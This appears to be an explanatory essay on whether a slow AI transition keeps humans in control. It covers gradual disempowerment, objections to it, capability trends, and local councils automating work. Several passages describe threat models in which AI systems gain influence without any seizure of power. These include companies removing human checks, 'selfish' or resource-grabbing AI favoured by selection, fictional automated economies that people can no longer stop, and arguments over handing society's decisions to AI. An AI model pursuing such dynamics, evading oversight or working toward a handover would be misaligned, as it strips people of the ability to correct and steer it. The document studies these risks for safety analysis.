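# Does a slow AI transition keep people in control, or let control slip away?

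## What a slow transition means, and what it would mean to lose control

A slow AI transition is one in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through the economy, government and daily life over decades instead of a few years. Many people who worry about AI hope for a slow transition because legislatures, courts and voters adjust slowly and would have a chance to keep up. Other researchers argue that a slow transition could still lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their collective influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps. Each step could seem reasonable at the time, and no person or machine would need to plan to seize power. This disagreement matters for every proposal to pause or slow AI, because delay might protect human control or might only make its loss take longer.

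### From minutes to decisions

The steps in a slow transition can be small, as an example from local government shows. The town of Lyndeborough, New Hampshire, used to hire four people to take minutes for its select board, planning board, zoning board and budget committee. Software now does most of that work. The town administrator, Geoffrey Allen, records each meeting, an AI service produces a transcript and then the minutes, and Allen corrects errors in dates, policy explanations and speakers' names (McLaughlin, 2026, *AI helps Lyndeborough achieve faster transparency*). Allen puts the saving at about $12,000, and the service costs $2,800 a year. The boards get their minutes the day after a meeting, whereas the town used to miss the deadlines in state law quite often. Allen said he would rehire the minute takers if residents had any problem with the practice.

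*AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) reports that Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils in England tested a more ambitious tool, a government prototype for householder applications, such as those for loft conversions. The software sorts and summarises the applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, but the officer still makes the decision. The government hopes to cut the average time per case from eight weeks to four.

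Now imagine that the initial assessments turn out to be good, officers accept nearly all of them, and the council gives each officer more cases. An officer who signs sixty assessments in a six-hour day has six minutes for each. A qualified person still approves every application, as in the trial, but in practice the software decides, and no councillor voted for that. This is nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information or authority to change them. At some point after the trial, the council lost meaningful control, which is the practical ability to understand, change and reverse what a system does.

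Written rules can lag behind the use of AI. Lyndeborough's select board approved an AI policy for town staff in August 2026, when AI software had already been writing the minutes for some weeks (McLaughlin, 2026, *Lyndeborough approves townwide AI policy*). In Wales, Llanelli Town Council voted to postpone a motion calling for an AI policy, though its leaders say they are not against having one (Peters, 2026, *Llanelli row over AI rules*). Two small towns are little evidence about governments in general, but they do show how ordinary this lag looks to the people involved.

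### Three kinds of slowness

People use "slow" to mean three different things, and much of the argument about slow transitions comes from mixing them up. Capability may grow slowly, so that each year's best systems are only a little better than the last. Diffusion may be slow, so that systems take a long time to spread into everyday use, however capable they are. Or capability may stop growing for years, because of a treaty or a technical limit, for example. Each of these could strengthen human control or weaken it, and each would weaken it in a different way.

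If AI capabilities grow slowly, planning officers would have years with one version of the software before the next arrived, and would learn where it goes wrong. But no single release would give anyone a reason to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this the "boiling the frog" problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They are writing about an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over much of the work of research and technological progress speeds up enormously. If each advance towards it is modest, they write, people may struggle to agree that anything serious is happening. They propose settling on a trigger point in advance, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers.

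An advantage of slow diffusion is that most people stay practised at working without AI. If one council's software goes badly wrong, neighbouring councils still have officers who assess applications by hand, and a baseline for comparison. But AI can become much more capable even while it spreads slowly. A council that waited until 2036 might go from paper files straight to a system far more capable than anything its staff had supervised. And while most organisations wait, the few that adopt early could gain a large advantage. This raises the separate danger of power concentration, in which a small group of people gains control over everyone else.

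AI would keep spreading even if its capability stayed at one level for a long time. This kind of slow transition looks the safest, because auditors could test the same system for years and courts could build up case law about it. But suppose capability had frozen in June 2026, when the English prototype came out. More councils would adopt the tool, officers trained in the old way would retire, and by the 2040s a planning department might be unable to function without software that had not improved since 2026. A pause in AI development would not by itself interrupt that process. This matters for proposals such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human experts in almost every field) by about ten years.

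A slow transition is also different from a late one. One way MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest to slow an intelligence explosion is to start it earlier. If developers make the easy improvements in algorithms now, there will be less room for sudden improvement when AI begins to automate research, so the peak rate of change will be lower. Someone who wants a more gradual transition might therefore support a plan that someone who only wants AI to arrive later would oppose.

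### The pace in December 2026

AI capability is growing fast, and the growth has sped up. The evaluation organisation METR tracks it with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That rate slightly more than triples the horizon each year. Even at that pace, if a council takes a year to agree on an AI policy, the newest systems will be much more capable than the ones it had in mind when it started. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to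 measure.

Professional forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, the leading model's horizon had risen from about five hours to about twelve, with only two and a half months between releases. The twelve-hour estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart.

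Part of the speed-up comes from AI's own contribution to AI research. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, a leading developer, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

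Success on well-defined tasks does not translate directly into useful work in an office. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. I don't think these results contradict each other, because the benchmarks measure what models can do under good conditions, while the companies' data come from messier work.

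In the summer of 2026, models could already finish some programming tasks that take a person more than a working day, yet Lyndeborough seemed to be among the first towns in its region to use AI for meeting minutes. At the end of 2026, AI capabilities are growing fast, with no plateau, but adoption is uneven. Anyone who wants capabilities to grow slowly will have to act to slow that growth.

### What counts as losing control

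Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. The first two draw on ordinary notions of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise would not do. It can be harmless, as with a good basketball coach whose team has agreed to the training regime, but Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate. Power to do something is the capacity to act, and incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. The third form, disenfranchisement, applies to humanity as a whole and means that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Under full disenfranchisement, neither elections nor a human dictator would steer society.

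Bales wrote about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. Bales mentions but sets aside a gradual route, in which the spread of AI into more settings might make the world too complex for people to understand and steer. The definitions still apply to that route. Disenfranchisement comes closest to what critics of a slow transition fear, and its definition doesn't require a seizure of power. Bales allows in a footnote that many systems with narrow goals might together cause disenfranchisement without any of them aiming at it.

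People could also live comfortably while disenfranchised. One party can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer, grows rich and leaves everyone healthier. Lyndeborough's residents also benefit, by getting their minutes sooner. Rising living standards are therefore weak evidence that people still have a say. A population suffers relative disempowerment if its share of influence shrinks while it lives well, and absolute disempowerment if it can no longer secure even its basic needs.

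How long a loss of control lasts matters as much as its size. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor temporary delegation is enough by itself. In their view, people need to keep a practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, but they don't need to supervise every action or understand every component.

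Their notation helps to keep the two conditions apart. H_agency(t), on a scale from 0 to 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at time t. Q_agency stands for the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous process is under way:

Q_agency = P(no permanent loss of agency | hazardous process)

Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way to measure either H or Q, and they describe the 0-to-1 scale as shorthand. One can be high while the other is low or falling. A country that had handed most of its administration to software, but kept trained staff and a tested plan for switching back, would have a low H and perhaps a high Q. A country where people still made most decisions, but were losing the skills and institutions for overruling machines, might have a high H and a falling Q, yet it would look healthier than the first.

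Whether a council can take back work it has delegated depends more on practical conditions than on law. Lyndeborough could do it easily, by finding four minute takers and about $12,000. But the town might then miss the state's deadlines again, which is already a small reason not to go back. Going back would be much harder for the imaginary planning department. The council keeps every legal power to switch the software off, but the officers who could do the work have left, the budget assumes a four-week turnaround, and applicants expect it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same pattern at the scale of a civilisation, where people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

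### Time to respond, or time to erode

The simplest argument for a slow transition is that human institutions don't speed up when technology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched that of human researchers. They get this figure by multiplying a roughly 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power. Total research effort currently grows by less than 5 percent a year. They conclude that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people went on thinking, negotiating and voting at the same pace as before.

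"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how faster progress would affect decisions by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Treaties take years to negotiate, terms of office run for years, and regulation already lags behind digital technology, which is known as the "pacing problem". A slower intelligence explosion would give decision-makers more time to react thoughtfully.

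This is a strong argument against great speed but a weaker one for slowness, because it shows that people decide badly when rushed but not what they would do with more time. The opposing position is that organisations given extra years will mostly keep doing what saves them money, which is to delegate to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed this argument in a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse include it in their list of dangers, under "value erosion". They write that people might hand over influence voluntarily and gradually, and that competition might ensure this happens whether or not it leaves anyone better off.

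Sienicki and Sienicki have a formula that locates the disagreement. They write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems and C_control for society's combined capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither term has an agreed unit, and a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, so the formula is an aid to thought and no more. Advocates of slowness want to hold down the growth of C_AI and expect C_control to catch up. Their critics doubt the second part. If years of delegation drain away the skills and habits of oversight, C_control falls, and the gap can widen even while AI stands still.

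## The argument that gradual change can disempower people, and the main objections

The idea that people could lose control slowly, without anyone plotting against them, is older than today's AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins its survey of the idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. One of these was a "whimper" in which evolutionary pressures wear away people's core values. Bostrom pointed out that a whimper might take a long time, but that near-term choices could determine whether it happened at all. People might therefore need to act early to prevent even a slow decline.

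In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested how machine learning might cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Machine learning helps people get what they can measure, which often differs from what they want. For example, a planning department can measure how fast it handles applications more easily than whether the town is becoming a better place to live. Christiano also expected training to produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour, which expand their own influence until they dominate a system, which then suddenly breaks down. In 2024 Atoosa Kasirzadeh described "accumulative" AI risk, in which many smaller harms weaken the economy and political institutions until some event triggers a collapse.

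Christiano and Kasirzadeh both foresaw a crisis at the end. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that humanity could permanently lose its influence without one, even if no AI system ever made a sudden leap in ability.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues start their argument with what they call societal systems, large structures such as the economy, a state or a culture that people shape and depend on. They first claim that these systems serve people fairly well today, but that nothing in the systems themselves guarantees it. People have been bought and sold in markets, and states have robbed and murdered their own citizens.

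The second claim explains why the systems still serve people as well as they do. Some of people's influence is explicit, or deliberate, as when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The rest is implicit and comes from the system's need for their work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more. A customer can buy a coffee in any rich city because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want to earn a living, and can pay for it because they have a job elsewhere in the same economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People earn most of the economy's income by working, and how they spend it guides what firms produce.

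Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin (2025) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Oil states, which depend less on their citizens for revenue, are the closest existing example of what happens when that need weakens. Culture has had a similar limit, because ideas used to spread only through human minds, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

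According to the third claim, people lose both sorts of influence if societal systems come to need less of their work and thought. This is true almost by definition for implicit influence, but less obvious for explicit influence, because people would keep the legal right to strike or boycott. But a strike works only if the employer can't run the business without the strikers, and a boycott hurts a firm only if the boycotters have money to spend. Voting is a harder case for the claim, since a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Duvenaud answers that politicians will promise to keep humans in charge but then find that competition leaves them no workable way to do it, so voters can elect a new government and still get the same policy.

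The whole argument depends on this third claim, but there is little evidence for it because no modern economy has yet run without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that it is hard to recognise how much implicit influence matters, because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

The fourth claim is that AI systems would strengthen incentives that already work against people, without adding new ones. Media companies test variations of their products to find out what keeps users scrolling, and the results can be addictive. AI systems could search through far more variations and find psychological weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

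The fifth claim is that losses of control in one system would spread to others. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Attempts to repair the damage can also spread it. Suppose AI does most of the work, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone enough to live on. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative, but this government would get its money from AI companies. Citizens would lose their economic influence over the state, which would gain power over them because they couldn't live without its payments.

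Duvenaud expects this to make politics nastier. If the budget for basic incomes is fixed, any group that wins a larger payment takes it from the others, so people have a reason to want their neighbours to have less political influence. And if a third of the population has no work and plenty of time to protest, governments may decide that they can no longer allow civil liberties. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since people would lose political power because they had become such effective campaigners. Duvenaud confirmed that he meant this, but conceded that the budget might not be fixed, because citizens could campaign together for a larger one.

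The sixth claim is the conclusion that if the economy, the state and culture all move away from what people want at about the same time, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

### Prosperity without influence

Relative disempowerment could look like success. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which labour's share of GDP falls towards zero while people live well on dividends or state payments. Growth is rapid, but an increasing share of it goes into computing infrastructure and projects that mean nothing to humans. They compare the cultural effects to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, although their cultures have little influence in the modern states around them.

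In the absolute version, AI-run industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become unaffordable even if entertainment costs almost nothing. Duvenaud puts this stage much later, after a possibly long period in which "things are kind of OK". He imagines a family living in great luxury on an acre of land while the economy around it keeps doubling. Eventually the authorities see the family as decadent, because the same land and power could support millions of virtual beings they consider more deserving.

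The claim of absolute disempowerment needs much more evidence than the claim of relative disempowerment. Relative disempowerment could happen even if every law stayed in force. Absolute disempowerment requires either that property rights fail or that people's incomes fall behind the price of necessities while the economy produces more of almost everything.

### What the argument implies about pace

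None of the six claims requires AI to improve quickly. A society that stops needing its workers over forty years ends up in the same position as one that stops needing them over four, unless it uses the extra time to give people another source of influence. So slowing AI down would not by itself prevent gradual disempowerment.

Speed still matters to parts of the argument, because a slower transition would give the law and the public more time to adapt. The law regulates human labour heavily, through minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, but hardly regulates AI labour. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this will continue because law tends to lag behind technology. They also think people would need time to become wary of AI companions and skilful propaganda bots, as they did with spam, online radicalisation and addictive games.

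A slow transition would probably worsen another cause of disempowerment. Once people expect software to take over a job, students stop training for it and firms stop paying for training. Skilled workers become scarce, which strengthens the case for automation. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Because expectations drive it, a long and widely announced transition would give it more time to work.

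A slow transition could also hide the danger. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If the rise lasted twenty years, most voters would have no reason to object until near the end.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would slow the loss of human influence rather than AI research. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenues to subsidise human work in important fields. Kulveit and colleagues call such limits "stopgaps". Each limit requires giving up something valuable, and the more it requires, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that adopts the limits alone may also fall behind others.

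They would like people to use the extra time to develop faster and more representative forms of democracy, and AI delegates that can argue for a person's interests. They would also like to know what it would mean for a civilisation of people and machines to serve the people in it. They say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they think delay is valuable only if people use it well.

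### Would people still own the wealth?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts several of its points. He agrees that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that removing this constraint is worrying. But he does not think people would lose economic power if they lost their wages, because they would still own capital.

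Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of capital, roughly the American split, and AI then takes over all the work. If AI systems receive no wages, the whole 100 goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earn the 60 and the government taxes it at half, people still get 70, made up of the owners' 40 and 30 in tax. Davidson expects AI wages to be lower than that, because companies can quickly make more AI workers, and competition would then push their pay down to the cost of running them.

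By the same arithmetic, workers lose the 60 they used to earn, which now goes to shareholders or reaches everyone else through the government. Davidson accepts this and says the economics points strongly towards a concentration of wealth. He denies only that humanity as a whole would be left without wealth.

Beren Millidge, in an essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that owning capital is not enough to stay in power during rapid technological growth. Millidge and Duvenaud both give the example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but they still missed most of the new wealth. The example is weaker evidence for human disempowerment than it first appears, because by Duvenaud's own account the aristocrats became only a little poorer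 in absolute terms, and the winners were other humans. Davidson could accept all of this and still expect some group of humans to hold power.

Kulveit made a better reply in the comments under Davidson's post, arguing that shares and tax revenues are worth something only while a state protects them, so people who live on capital depend more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why this would be any truer than it is today. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That answer is convincing. As in the redistribution example, people end up relying on one institution that no longer relies on them.

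As an example, the same commenter said that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their financial advice. This is partly out of date. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, though anyone who bought them then had missed the company's earlier growth. Other commenters replied that the law restricts AI systems at least as tightly as people. If so, the rules widen the gap between rich and poor people but give AI systems no advantage over either.

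Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to collect at least a small rent forever, but he thinks they would be very vulnerable as the nominal owners of a machine economy they neither run nor understand. So Davidson's objection holds against the claim that all humans must become poor. It gives much less reassurance about people who own little, and it doesn't show that those who own a lot would decide how the economy develops.

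Davidson extended the objection to culture. He argued that if people have the money, human customers will decide which films, songs and news succeed, even if AI systems produce most of them. Kulveit replied that culture also shapes customers' tastes. For example, anonymous accounts on X run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that make the content. But a shareholder in a clickbait company wants it to make money, and may have no opinion about how it affects its readers.

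### Misaligned AI, or a few powerful people?

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are all cases of another, more familiar danger. In some, the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend. In the rest, the AI does as it is told, and power ends up with the few people who give the orders. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

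Much of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He thinks people could still lose their influence in a world full of such systems. He agrees with Davidson that the danger goes away if "aligned" means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection. Davidson replied that even the weaker kind of alignment would make him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

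Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about who runs a state. Davidson pictures a few dozen people at the head of the leading governments and AI companies, and asks why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation possible even between rivals who could gain by cheating once. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large institutions, where the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. In his view, if an American government AI is loyal to the government as an institution, officials will keep only nominal oversight of the state, and if it is loyal to the president instead, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship.

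Kulveit cited Britain as an example of how formal and real power can differ, since officials there collect taxes and do much else in the name of a king who has almost no say in it. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples and the nearby French Revolution in mind. On that reading, the history of monarchy resembles an AI takeover more than a gradual loss of power. The commenter allowed that persuasion had also played some part, because the wittiest writers of the eighteenth century were mostly commoners who wanted more power for the people, and aristocrats read them anyway.

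One of Kulveit's co-authors described how even powerful people could knowingly give up control. A leader might accept a bargain that brings a century of wealth and power, after which the leader's AI takes over the estate and does as it likes. Anyone who refuses such bargains has to compete with those who accept. Davidson thought this scenario still depended on misalignment, since the leader could hand the estate to an AI that shared the leader's aims. The co-author replied that safer systems may perform much worse than less safe ones. In that case, people could know how to align AI and still not do it because their competitors don't.

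Davidson then tried to write the strongest version of the argument. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that do not seek power but use most of the resources they control for things people would find worthless. Anyone who wants to compete has to use these systems. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, and prefer AI products that tell them not to worry. More than 99 percent of the wealth could be wasted this way without anyone attacking anyone. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. His main doubt was whether such half-aligned AI could last. Companies could have millions of AI systems research alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, and a slow transition would give them years to finish.

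This is Davidson's strongest objection, because Kulveit and his co-authors have not shown in any detail how the heads of the most powerful governments and companies would lose power to AI systems that faithfully serve them. But most people would still lose their influence over the economy and the state, whether it went to machines or to a few dozen executives and officials. The two outcomes differ mainly in their remedy, because limits on what AI may decide do little against a small group that controls obedient AI.

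### Would people notice in time?

Davidson also argues that gradual problems are easier to deal with than sudden ones. By the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes visible, it may be too late to stop it. Gradual disempowerment would unfold in public over years. People would understand it better over time, they could use AI to help them respond, and if it began to threaten everyone, everyone would have a strong reason to act. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

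Much of the hope for a slow transition rests on this argument, which has two weak points. The first is that relative disempowerment might never feel like an emergency. If wages rise before they collapse, and living standards keep rising even after that, people may not have a strong reason to act until late, if ever. Duvenaud and his colleagues questioned how much good advice helps, noting that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers. Davidson partly conceded the point. He thought AI advisers would probably warn people that they were about to die, but might not warn them clearly enough about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been.

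The other weak point is that people's ability to respond may shrink too. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the profits on influencing regulation and public opinion, just when workers have less to bargain with. Duvenaud therefore wants societies to improve their institutions while people still have the power to defend them. He thinks there is a 70 to 80 percent chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. That estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks people will most likely lose some of their power gradually and then lose control to misaligned AI or to some much faster takeover.

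Whether people would notice in time depends on what organisations and voters do when automation goes wrong slowly. Argument alone can't settle that, but some fields have been automating their decisions for decades and may provide evidence.

### Is a handover a loss?

Davidson also disputes that people should want to keep control, which this argument assumes. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could make better decisions in their interest. A handover, in which people deliberately let AI systems make society's main decisions, could then be very good, and refusing it could be a grave mistake.

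Duvenaud replies that keeping control is the cautious choice. People who keep it can decide later to create whatever future they find best, including one that they leave to machines, but they can't take back a decision to give it up. His estimate of the chance of doom would fall from 70 or 80 percent to 5 or 10 if he thought that a future full of competing, intelligent machines was good in itself.

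AI companies quarrelled publicly over this question in November 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

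Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks will often save lives. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he said society should never give up self-determination for efficiency. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human agency while building the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Williams (2026) rejected the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, and argued that Amodei's own writing, and more explicit statements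 by other leaders at Anthropic, make it reasonable to infer support for handover.

No company leader in this dispute openly defended letting AI govern society, but others do. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks when most of humanity would have consented. She also describes an employee of a large AI company who expected rule by a benevolent AI and did not want it, but saw no alternative.

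Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks such resignation is common in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his explanation that people in AI share an intuition that machines will take over the running of society, and believe this is inevitable without agreeing that it is good. In a lecture, Ball urged his audience to reject that belief. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own. If resignation is as common as he thinks, expecting to lose control may make the loss more likely, much as students stop training for jobs they expect to vanish.

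Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear enough in a single case. An AI that designs a drug does not govern anyone. But organisations delegate one task after another. If a council lets software assess loft conversions, and later lets it draft the local plan and set the budget too, it is hard to say at which step the council handed over the job of governing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, confirms that Amodei's reply fits his earlier public statements, and calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since people already let AI make some decisions every time they use it. He complains that the leaders of all the companies know the public does not want a handover, but have suggested only alternatives that are worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids both problems is not to build superintelligent AI.

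## Stock trading: what competition does to human oversight over decades

Human review takes time and money, so an organisation that keeps it may lose business to rivals that don't. Organisations that gain an advantage from a practice tend to grow at the expense of those that avoid it, an effect called selection pressure. If dropping human review brings even a small advantage, this pressure could remove most human review over several decades, even if few managers ever decided that people should lose control. American share trading is a good test of this argument because software took over much of the work in the first decade of this century, and regulators have had years to respond.

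### Why careful organisations might lose out

A single company could remove its human checks on AI without much thought. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines staff who check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the company removes the checks "in the name of efficiency". Once the system has spent a year writing good advertisements from detailed instructions, managers find it simpler to ask for a whole campaign. They may then give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, so it can carry out its plans. In this scenario, companies that resist these changes lose out to competitors that adopt them.

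Hendrycks bases the argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so selection can also act on web browsers, business habits or AI systems. Hendrycks expects it to favour "selfish" AI, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whatever they intend. For example, a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will sometimes make its owner more money.

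The conditions show that some selection will happen, but not how strong it will be or what it will favour. Customers and courts also affect which systems spread, and may prefer honest ones. Hendrycks accepts that how strong the pressure will be is an open question, but expects it to be high if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if companies and countries compete hard.

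In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe where such competition might lead in a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces them. Firms that keep human workers can't match their automated competitors' prices, and nearly all of them automate or close. Goods get cheaper and life improves in almost every country. Meanwhile, automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on these companies for their basic needs and can't stop them.

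The story is fiction, but it includes a pressure that is easy to overlook. A fast company prefers to deal with other fast companies, because a partner that takes a week to approve a contract slows it down. Each firm that automates therefore gives its trading partners another reason to do the same, so the advantage of dropping human review could grow as the practice spreads.

Governments have rivals too. *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article in International Studies Quarterly by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, examines how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. "Anarchy" here means that no authority stands above the states. With AI, the concern is that a country that kept people in its offices and armies could lose ground to one that replaced them with AI, whatever its citizens wanted.

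History partly supports this. *Technological Change and the International System* found that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. It attributes this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion by countries that get ahead. But many states also gave their citizens the vote in that period, so faster adoption under rivalry doesn't have to reduce people's influence. The effect depends on whether the new technology makes a state need its people more or less.

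### A smooth transition that still ends badly

The forum essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* takes the argument furthest. It assumes that AI improves smoothly, that developers learn a good deal from experiments on near-human systems, and that superintelligent systems are somewhat nice. It also assumes that defensive technology stops any system that tries to seize power, and that Earth becomes a protected zone with something like property rights. The author calls these hopeful assumptions very unrealistic. Even if they held, the author guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 years far too long an estimate.

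The argument depends on digital minds being easy to copy and modify. Some of them may be "grabby", meaning they try to take as many resources as they can. Their descendants will be grabby too, and will own more than the others. While the solar system has unused resources, this might harm nobody. Once those run out, grabby minds can grow only by taking from others. A coalition of kinder minds could agree to prevent this, but only while it was still the strongest. Digital minds could run so fast that a year's delay might give them hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time, enough for many generations of competitors to evolve. The essay's practical conclusion is that permanent safeguards have to come early, even in a smooth transition.

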